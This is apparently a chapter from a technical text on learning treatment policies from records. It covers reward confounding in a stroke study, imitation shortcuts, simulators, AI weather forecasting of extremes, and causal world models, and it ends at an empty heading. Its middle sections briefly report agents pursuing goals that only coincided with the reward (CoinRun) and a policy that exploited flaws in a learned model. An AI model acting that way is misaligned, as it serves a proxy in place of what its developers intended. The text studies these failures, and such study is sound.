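Rhee's stroke study shows how an apparently significant improvement can come from how ill the patients were. It covers 44,894 patients admitted to 20 Korean hospitals since 2018 and six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One version of the reward also penalised early deterioration. With that version, a policy learned by conservative Q-learning scored 0.0101 higher than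 the doctors' decisions in fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002).

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early deterioration from their condition before treatment, and subtracted these predictions from the reward. The reward was now high when a patient did better than expected, and a mild stroke alone was no longer enough. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). In an analysis of 35,744 patients that used disability after one year, the same kind of correction changed a gain of 0.0133 to a loss of 0.0004.

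The original gain of 0.0101 was tiny in any case. Rhee takes one point on the disability scale as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and one point corresponds to about 0.167 in the reward. The gain is about 6% of that.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", because the reward reflects how ill patients were on arrival. A prediction made before treatment is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting it lowers the true value of every policy by the same amount and can't change the difference between two policies. If the estimated difference changes, the original evaluation probably had not accounted fully for how ill the patients were, perhaps because the policy's state had only 421 features, while the prognosis model used 743. Some of the change may also come from a difference in scale, because the corrected reward, as Rhee defines it, leaves out an extra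 penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

The correction is also a stress test and doesn't estimate the treatment's benefit. Rhee calculates that it may remove 24% to 27% of a real effect. When Rhee corrected only the disability score and not the early deterioration, the policy appeared 0.0065 worse than the doctors. Estimates that change this much with the definition of the reward can't support a claim of improvement, but they don't rule out a benefit.

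The study has other limitations. Rhee, its sole author, works for a company, JLK, and the data come from one country's specialist hospitals, where doctors already follow treatment guidelines closely. Although the method treats each stay as two decisions, 98.3% of the features did not change between them, so this was nearly a one-step problem. The p-values come from 15 rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data, which can make results look more certain than they are. The uncorrected gain had an E-value of 18.37, but Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a small gain can have a high E-value if it is estimated precisely.

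A developer can still check an estimated gain with little effort by subtracting predicted prognosis from the reward. If the gain disappears, the first estimate was not trustworthy.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning fits a model that predicts what an expert would do in each state, then uses the prediction as the action, without using rewards. Because it learns from correlations, it can pick up shortcuts, which can be worse in a policy than in a forecast.

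Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem causal confusion in 2019. Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the training video, it predicts the driver's next action. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of video frames, always in runs of 20. A rule that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous frame is wrong only on the first frame of each run and the first frame after it. That is two frames out of 200, so the rule is 99% accurate on held-out video. But a car that starts with the light off and drives itself by this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only when the car brakes.

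A camera angle that hides the dashboard would produce a safer car, even though the model would have less information and might be less accurate on the recordings. Hiding the dashboard light doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the car's own speed can be a similar shortcut. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found in 2019 that imitation-trained cars in a driving simulator sometimes stopped and did not start again. In the recordings, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later.

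Liao and colleagues warn that policies learned from medical records may reproduce how doctors withdraw treatment when they move a dying patient to comfort care. Doctors may stop treatment after a conversation with the family that the records leave out. A model that imitates the doctors could then learn that very ill patients need less treatment.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by training policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then identifying the right subset by trying the policies out or asking the expert about selected situations. Stéphane Ross and colleagues instead let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and trained on the answers. Both methods need information that the original recordings don't contain.

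### What trial and error leaves unsolved

Letting a program act removes several of these failures. Hidden confounding disappears because the program chooses the actions itself. The estimated value of an overrated action falls once the program has tried it often enough. In a simulator, a car that never brakes soon crashes, so training penalises the dashboard shortcut.

However, trial and error can only distinguish between strategies that earn different rewards during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

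This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to reach a result that only coincided with the reward during training. Running to the right earned exactly as much as going to the coin in every training level, so more training on the same levels would not have helped. The reward was correct, and neither confounding nor a lack of attempts caused the failure. Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels.

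Rohin Shah and colleagues described another case in the same year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert who knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player who used a wrong order, the agent followed the new player despite receiving penalties.

The coin's location is a shortcut, like the marker on the X-rays. The developer has to break the correlation deliberately or test the agent where it no longer holds. Trial and error doesn't fix a badly chosen reward either. An agent trained on the OVISS reward in a perfect copy of a hospital would still learn that 20 extra hours in intensive care make up for a death.

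### What newer methods assume about missing information

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that reinforcement learning for sepsis assumes no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and gives a clinician's overall impression of a patient as an example of what the records omit. Several methods published in 2026 relax this assumption or a related one, but each requires another assumption instead.

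Liao and colleagues address unrecorded confounders. They combine datasets from different places and use instrumental variables, negative controls or proxies (recorded variables that carry information about a hidden confounder). The developer must know the causal graph well enough to say which mechanisms differ between places and which stay the same. The proxies must also reflect every relevant variation in the confounder. So far, the method is supported by proofs and numerical experiments.

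Kim and colleagues study a more tractable problem, in which the records contain every confounder but some of them are unavailable when the policy is in use. A hospital's records might include patients' incomes, for example, while its rules forbid a treatment tool from using them. Many developers would simply delete the income column before training. Doing so turns income into a hidden confounder. Kim and colleagues keep it in the model of the doctors' behaviour and leave it out of the new policy, so that each step has the weight

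π(aₜ | history without income) / b(aₜ | full history)

The method can also estimate how much value the policy loses because it can't use income, which helps a hospital decide whether income data is worth collecting. It does not help with a confounder that is also missing from the records.

The recorded action may be wrong, for instance because a nurse charted a dose late or a doctor's order was never carried out. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, use the patient's next state to help infer which treatment the patient received. They assume that the record is more informative than a guess, and that the reward and the next state are independent given the true action and the current state. The second assumption is doubtful in sepsis, where researchers often calculate part of the reward from changes in the patient's condition.

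*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses outcomes that are missing not at random. For example, patients who feel worse may be more likely to skip a questionnaire about their health, but the hospital still has their later test results. Among patients who answered, the method learns how outcomes relate to the next state, such as the later test results, and uses that relation to fill in the missing outcomes. Every possible outcome must have some chance of being recorded, and the next state must carry enough information to tell the outcomes apart. The theory also requires the new policy to resemble the doctors' decisions increasingly closely at later steps, so it does not cover a policy that departs from them throughout.

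These methods are useful when someone who knows the hospital can defend the assumptions behind them. Otherwise, the developer is still relying on an untestable assumption, and the new one is harder to explain to a doctor.

### A checklist for a learned policy

Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind: running fitted Q-evaluation, reporting effective sample size, testing sensitivity to hidden confounders, correcting the reward for prognosis, comparing with methods outside reinforcement learning, and testing stability across subgroups. The checks come from experience with one registry, and no one has validated them elsewhere. Rhee found that three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, had not reported fitted Q-evaluation. The table adds checks for the problems with timing, simple baselines and the choice of reward.

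| Question | Check | Reason to distrust the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is this really a sequence of decisions? | Measure how much the state changes between steps | Almost nothing changes; estimate the effect of a single action instead |
| Did the information exist before the action? | Trace the time of every measurement; repeat the analysis with other step lengths | Recommendations change when the timing is corrected or the steps are shorter |
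| Did doctors ever do this? | Count recommended actions in each state and over whole stays; report the effective sample size | A handful of patients determine the result; Rhee suggests a minimum of 10% of the sample |
| Does the estimated value hold up? | Use fitted Q-evaluation on separate patients, with a second method where the data allow | Q-learning's own value is at least twice as high, or the two methods disagree |
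| Would a worthless policy also pass? | Score random treatment, no treatment and a simple rule in the same way | One of them does as well as the learned policy |
| What did doctors know that the file leaves out? | Ask them; use negative controls and an E-value | A plausible hidden factor could explain the gain |
| Does the gain depend on the reward? | Change the weights; subtract predicted prognosis; examine deaths or disability directly | The gain disappears, or the reward ranks outcomes in an order that patients would reject |
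| Does the policy depend on a shortcut? | Test it where suspected clues, such as the previous action, no longer fit | It repeats the last action or ignores a change that should matter |
| Does it work elsewhere? | Evaluate it at hospitals that supplied no training data | The benefit appears only at the original site |
| Where does it depart furthest from practice? | Have doctors review those cases without telling them which choice came from the policy | They find recommendations that would be dangerous |

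## Using simulators and models of how the situation evolves

Records show only what happened under the decisions people made at the time. A simulator is a model that computes the consequences of chosen actions, so a developer can use one to try a new policy thousands of times without harming anyone. The results apply to real patients only if simulated patients respond to treatment as real ones do.

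### Three kinds of simulator

A mechanistic simulator consists of equations from known science. Suppose that a patient swallows a pill containing D milligrams of a drug. A fraction F of it reaches the blood almost at once and spreads through V litres of fluid, and the body then removes a constant share of what is left each hour. The concentration after t hours is

C(t) = (F D / V) e^(−kt)

If a 100 mg pill produces a blood concentration of 10 mg/l at first and 5 mg/l four hours later, then F/V is 0.1 per litre and k is about 0.17 per hour. With the equation, these two blood samples are enough to predict the concentration at any time after a pill of any size, including sizes nobody has taken. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its equations describe how meals and insulin change blood glucose, and each virtual patient has their own values for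 properties such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties.

A learned dynamics model replaces the equations with a flexible function, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It can learn patterns that no one has described, but it needs far more data. If it were trained only on records of 100 mg pills, it would have almost no basis for predicting the effect of a 200 mg pill.

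A learned model also inherits any confounding in its data. If the hospital's records of the infection drug leave out severity, a model trained on them will predict more deaths with the drug than without it, even though the drug saves lives. Simulating more patients doesn't correct this. A mechanistic simulator has the same problem if its developers estimate the drug's effect from those records, but they may be able to use an estimate from a randomised trial instead.

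A hybrid simulator keeps the known equations and learns only what they leave out:

ds/dt = f(s, a; θ) + g(s, a)

Here f contains the equations, with parameters θ such as k, and g is a neural network. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model of the atmosphere that Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024, solves equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Developers usually have to keep g small. Otherwise g can compensate for a wrong value of k, and the simulator will fit the data even though its equations describe the patient incorrectly.

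### From equations to a decision

The developer first chooses the variables that make up the simulator's state. The state has to include the variables through which the action affects the outcome. If the developer will fit the simulator to past decisions, the state also has to include whatever influenced those decisions.

Calibration then finds the parameter values that best reproduce the measurements. A common method minimises

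Σᵢ (yᵢ − C_θ(tᵢ, Dᵢ))² / σᵢ²

where yᵢ is a measured concentration, C_θ is the simulator's prediction for that time and dose, and σᵢ is the size of the measurement error.

A model may fit the data equally well with different parameter values. Blood samples taken after a pill determine F/V, the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood divided by the volume it spreads through, but not F and V separately. The samples look the same whether the whole dose reaches the blood and spreads through 10 litres or half of it does and spreads through 5 litres. An injection puts the whole dose into the blood, so 300 mg would produce a concentration of 30 mg/l if V is 10 litres and 60 mg/l if V is 5 litres. A blood test after one small injection would therefore distinguish the two cases, which no amount of data from pills could do.

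The developer should therefore validate the simulator against an action that wasn't used to fit it. Testing it on new patients who also took pills would be a weaker check, because the results would be excellent whichever value of V the developer had picked.

If no such test is possible, the developer has to account for the uncertainty by keeping every set of parameter values that fits the data and simulating each candidate action under all of them. If concentrations above 35 mg/l are toxic, an injection of 300 mg is safe under one value of V and dangerous under the other, while 175 mg is safe under both. A developer who kept only one best-fitting value might have recommended 300 mg without knowing that it could be toxic.

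### Small errors over many steps

A simulator that moves forward in steps uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors accumulate. Suppose that each step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After T steps, the total is

e_T = ε (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply εT when L is 1. With a one-step error of 0.01, the error after 20 steps is 0.2 if errors only add up. If each step also multiplies the existing error by 1.2, it is about 1.9. If each step shrinks the error to 0.8 of its size, as might happen in a body that restores its own balance, the total never exceeds 0.05.

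When errors grow, a more accurate model has limited benefit. Halving the one-step error to 0.005 halves the total after 20 steps, but the total still reaches 1.9 less than four steps later. A low one-step error is so weak as evidence that a simulator is good enough that developers should test it over the whole period the decision covers.

Researchers can also train a model by having it continue from its own predictions. The learned weather model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) moves forward six hours at a time. In training, it ran on its own predictions for up to three days of forecast, so the loss covered accumulated errors as well as those from a single step.

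### Choosing actions inside a model

Model-based reinforcement learning uses a dynamics model to choose actions:

1. Fit a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action.
2. Search for good actions inside the model. One way is to simulate many sequences of actions from the current state, take the first action of the best sequence, and plan again after seeing the result. Another is to train a policy on simulated episodes.
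3. Try the resulting actions in reality, add the new data to the records, and refit the model.

The third step corrects mistakes, but someone who has only old records can't take it. Without it, the search in the second step tends to favor plans that the model overrates. If a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's errors about their values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will be overrated by 2.5 on average. Q-learning overrates rare actions for the same reason, but a planner can search through far more possibilities.

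In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. In one version, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived for 2,086 time steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game, no better than moving at random. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, this trick worked less reliably, and a policy trained in that version survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

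A more direct remedy is to penalise actions whose results the model can't predict well. In the method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, the planner maximises

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and u measures the model's uncertainty. Developers often estimate u by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ. They can also start simulated episodes from recorded states and stop after a few steps. With the growth rate of 1.2 above, the error after five steps is only 0.07. Neither remedy helps with confounding. Networks trained on the hospital's records without severity would all agree that the drug kills patients.

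Domain randomisation addresses the gap between a simulator and reality by training a policy in many versions of the simulator at once. The developer draws the parameters θ from a range and looks for the policy with the best average result:

max_π E_θ[J(π; θ)]

where J is the total reward that policy π earns in the version with parameters θ. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target in a simulator that varied properties such as mass and friction. The policy worked on the real arm without further training, while a policy trained without this variation failed. The method requires the real system to resemble something in the chosen range. A wider range makes this more likely, but it can also produce an overcautious policy, because the same actions have to work under very different conditions.

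### A simulated trial in diabetes

Researchers can also use simulators to test methods that learn from records. When they learn a policy from real patients' data, they rarely find out how well it would have worked. In a simulator, they can generate records of virtual patients, learn and evaluate a policy from those records alone, and then run it on the virtual patients to see whether the evaluation was right.

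*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* did this with ten adult, ten adolescent and ten child virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies before some human trials. The researchers used 18 patients for training, six for choosing settings and six for the final test. A reasonably good policy stood in for the clinician and adjusted the insulin infusion at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, producing ten million recorded steps.

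The researchers prepared several versions of these records. One kept the original timing, others averaged the data over two- or four-hour windows, as most studies of treatment policies do, and another treated every ten minutes as a separate decision. They trained a model to imitate the clinician on each version, along with two pessimistic methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. They repeated each combination 50 times.

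With the original timing, both pessimistic methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. Retrospective evaluation did not detect this drop, because fitted Q-evaluation on the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. It was fairly accurate on the records with the original timing.

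The researchers used the usual fix for leakage, building each state from measurements taken before the window, but this can reverse cause and effect. If a patient's glucose rises and a nurse then increases the insulin in the same window, the rise looks like a result of the extra insulin. In the records of 12,238 real intensive care patients on insulin infusions, more than 70% of the glucose readings and the adjustments that followed them appeared in the wrong order. Half of the insulin increases came within 14 minutes of the high reading, so the two often fell in the same window.

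Treating every ten minutes as a separate decision avoids these reversals but causes other problems. An earlier version of the study, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, explains that a policy trained this way can choose doses that are safe only if someone can correct them soon. The policy also has more chances to make mistakes, because a two-hour infusion becomes 12 decisions, and each small error can move the patient further from any state in the training data.

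The researchers recommend keeping the original intervals and discounting by elapsed time, so the Q-learning target becomes r + γ^Δt V(s′), where Δt is the time until the next decision. This seems sensible, but the figure of 60% may not apply to real hospitals. The intervals in the simulation were random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The virtual patients also had only a few recorded variables, which may have made the loss of detail more damaging. The trial included no model-based methods.

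Results from one simulator may not hold in another. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) compared common reinforcement learning methods on four simulated tasks: chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis and diabetes. The methods performed inconsistently once the simulators included noise, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs.

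### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is the best place to compare physics-based and learned simulators, because both predict the same events and their forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models train on decades of past weather data, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model.

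The equations of motion are the same in a record storm as in an ordinary one, but a learned model may never have encountered anything like it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained it on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015:

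- all the data
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes all cyclones of Category 3 and above
- the data without an equal number of random moments, keeping all the strong cyclones
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version, making 25 in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, every network made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

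Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though their predicted storms tended to be too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones failed badly. When a forecast began with a storm still gaining strength, their predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms went below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

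These networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so an emergency planner would have had no warning of this failure. Removing random moments from the training data did no harm, which means a smaller training set can't explain the failure.

However, the networks could learn from strong tropical cyclones in other oceans. Networks trained without one ocean's strong cyclones forecast its Category 5 storms much better than networks trained without any strong cyclones, and in the western Pacific they matched the fully trained networks on three of 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure falls just as low, probably because they get their energy from a different process.

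Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is older than the current leading models and takes less compute to train. Their results also cast doubt on the popular remedy of training a network to follow a known physical law. In strong cyclones, wind and pressure should balance in a particular way. All the networks they checked violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, including those that forecast the storms well. The violation therefore doesn't explain the failure, and correcting it might not help.

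A hybrid such as NeuralGCM should in theory extrapolate better, since it solves the equations for large-scale motion. But its learned part has the same shortage of extreme examples, and Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that it would do better before someone runs a similar test. They think it is more promising to generate strong artificial storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data.

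### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported that learned models also did worse on real record-breaking weather. HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was consistently better at forecasting these extremes than several learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

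Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an equal chance of being 30°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 35°C, so it never forecasts a record. HRES is a single simulation and gives either 30°C or 40°C, so it forecasts a record half the time. HRES may therefore look better on days when records fall, even if it contains no more information about tomorrow's temperature.

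They therefore compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. The ensembles came from two learned Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and from the European Centre's physics-based model. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

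| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models' advantage depends partly on which data count as the truth. The table uses the European Centre's operational estimates of the weather, which the learned models had also trained on. ERA5 contains about 623,000 records for 2022 and the operational estimates about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the learned and physics-based ensembles were much closer, and the physics-based one was better on records three days ahead. Against observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10%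 three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. The learned models' lead is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of data.

Other work also favours the learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares models by how accurate their forecasts could be after the best possible statistical correction. By this standard, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length in the study. A forecaster wouldn't know the best correction in advance, so this measures the information in the forecasts, not their accuracy as issued. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that studies of extremes often use different datasets, models, scores and definitions of an extreme, which helps explain why they disagree.

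The evidence on record heat now favors the learned models, though Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable. They also had to assess NeuralGCM separately, because it doesn't forecast temperature near the ground. Their results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in many other places, so global training data includes similar heat, whereas the cyclone test removed strong storms everywhere from the training data.

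### Where learned models now lead

Learned models forecast most global weather better than physics-based models, including the paths of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared probabilistic forecasts of cyclone positions for 41 storms in 2025. WeatherNext 2 did better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did better than the ensemble on 78%. But both learned models underestimated the strongest winds, and the ensemble's wind forecasts were closer.

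Part of this weakness came from the training data. ERA5 systematically understates the winds in cyclones because its grid is too coarse to capture them, so a model can reproduce it perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak. Alet and colleagues corrected this label error in a new model, WeatherNext Cyclones, by also training on measurements of nearly 5,000 cyclones.

Five days ahead, the new model's average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's ensemble. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a US physics-based model designed for cyclones. Most of the researchers work for Google, which built the model, but US and British forecasting agencies also took part. The results cover storms from years that the model had not trained on.

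Physics-based models remain useful even here. The US National Hurricane Center averages the forecasts of several models. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average reduced position errors by about 28% and wind speed errors by about 6%. For wind speed, the combination did better than the new model alone, and at longer ranges so did the physics-based average. Learned models also depend on physics-based ones for most of their training data and for the estimate of current weather that each forecast starts from.

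AI models may still forecast unusual storms poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. Pangu-Weather is an older model that produces a single forecast, so newer ensembles may do better. None of the more recent comparisons repeats the test of removing all strong storms from the training data, so it is still unknown whether current models can forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

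### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to simulators is that a wrong one can produce a policy that looks excellent but does harm. Suppose doctors want to keep the drug from the earlier example between 10 and 35 mg/l. The equation predicts that a 200 mg pill every six hours will eventually keep the concentration between about 11 and 31 mg/l. But suppose the liver can remove at most 2 mg/l per hour. The calibration data didn't reveal this limit because the body removes the drug more slowly than that after a 100 mg pill. With the larger and more frequent pills, the drug builds up, passing 35 mg/l at the third pill and 80 mg/l after two days, and the concentration is still rising.

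One response is to use an ensemble of simulators and distrust any policy for which they give different results. This works for uncertainty that the ensemble covers. In the drug example, however, changing the half-life from 4 hours to 3.5 or 4.5 gives peaks between 29 and 33 mg/l, so every simulator wrongly predicts that the policy is safe. The ensemble would have to include different equations, such as one that limits how fast the body can remove the drug, and the modeller would have to think of them. Domain randomisation has the same limitation. The physics-based weather ensemble had a similar problem with heat, as about four in ten heat records were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts.

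The other reply is to test the simulator's predictions in the field. The equation predicts a concentration of 9.6 mg/l twelve hours after the first pill, just before the third, but the patient's would be 16.5 mg/l. A single blood test would reveal the error before the drug reached a toxic level. The test works because the simulator made a precise prediction about something that doctors could measure early.

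Weather forecasters get this kind of check every day. Google has published live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones since June 2025, and forecasters can compare each one with the storm that followed. Medicine has much less such evidence. Of 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from records, only three had tested their policies prospectively in people, according to a review by the diabetes trial team.

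A simulator's treatment recommendations are also harder to check than weather forecasts. A forecast doesn't change the storm, so forecasters can score any number of models against the same result. A hospital that follows a simulator's dosing rule sees only what happens to patients under that rule, so it needs a comparison group to learn whether another rule would have been better.

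## Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

The methods described so far all need knowledge that a hospital's own records may not contain, such as why doctors chose a treatment. Large pretrained models, of which language models are the best known, might supply that knowledge. They learn from very large, varied datasets, usually by predicting the next item in a sequence, and people then adapt them to many tasks.

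### Pearl's objection and the replies

Judea Pearl argues that fitting curves to observations cannot answer questions about actions. In his 2018 book, *The Book of Why*, he wrote that deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. Language models have improved a lot since then, but the mathematical part of his argument doesn't depend on a model's size. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every causal system, observational data leave some questions about actions unanswered.

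In the hospital example, the same table of 1,000 patients implies that the infection drug causes either seven fewer deaths per 100 patients or 8.75 more, depending on the causal graph. With a million patients in the same proportions, both answers would still be possible. If the labels are noisy, more data can even make a model perform worse in a new setting.

The usual reply is that a language model's training data include experimental results as well as observations. For example, they contain reports of randomised trials, and the sentence "patients assigned to the drug died less often" carries information about P(death | do(drug)). Andrew Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that passive data, in which the learner chose none of the actions, can still record other people's experiments. Language models can also do experiments themselves, such as editing a program, running it and reading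 the result.

This reply is correct, but it helps only where someone has done the relevant experiment or the model can run it. If nobody has tested the hospital's drug in a trial, the model can't find the result in any text or produce it by running code on old records.

Text also contains many causal claims that nobody has tested. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (October 2026) describes an analysis of almost 200,000 social science articles. The researchers looked at cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time, and found causal language in 46% of the articles reviewed. When language models simplified research or explained its practical implications, they often made correlations sound even more causal. But with certain prompts, their summaries overstated causation less often than the papers' own abstracts.

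### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Even if a model's training data mix experiments with correlations, good performance in many settings might be evidence that it has learned the causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its regret is the gap between the result it gets and the best possible one. If an agent's regret stays small under a large enough set of distribution shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

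The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient is ill, without seeing the patient, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers tell it that every patient has had contact with a toxin, and that someone has also given the disease directly to a share λ of them. If the toxin causes the disease with probability p, the share of ill patients is

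(1 − λ)p + λ

A perfect agent switches its guess from "healthy" to "ill" when this share passes one half. If it switches at λ = 0.375, then p is 0.2. Suppose the agent switches at about 0.47 when nobody has had contact with the toxin, which implies a risk of 5%. The toxin therefore raises the risk by 15 percentage points, and the researchers have learned this causal effect from the agent's guesses alone.

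An imperfect agent's decisions give a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it might switch anywhere between 0.34 and 0.41, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions under these shifts.

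The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that influences its reward, and with random mixtures of those interventions, although it is allowed to know which shift has occurred. The right decision must depend on the environment. The agent's action must not change the environment, so the proof covers diagnosis but not treatment. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this last condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on cases where the action does change the environment.

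The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. This reading of the theorem supports Pearl. The pneumonia database had no patients treated at home, so no model trained on it alone could guarantee good decisions about whom to send home. Good performance at a few new hospitals doesn't show that a model has learned the causes either, because the proof requires success under far more shifts. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, models that used every feature did best in new settings without any causal model.

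### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that face many goals in one environment. They use "world model" to mean a model of P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state. People also use the term for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

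Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, the agent might choose between making an action succeed at most k times in n attempts and making it succeed more than k times. The value of k at which its choice changes shows how likely the action is to succeed.

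With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, it is at most 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and have almost no information about a rare event, such as a fatal drug reaction in a hospital.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails in medicine because death is irreversible. Two papers from 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, study harder cases, including agents that see only part of the state.

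In a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its action need not have a world model.

A model of P predicts what follows an action, but if two variables change in the same step, it generally doesn't show which one influences the other, so it is still not a full causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

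### Street maps and planetary orbits

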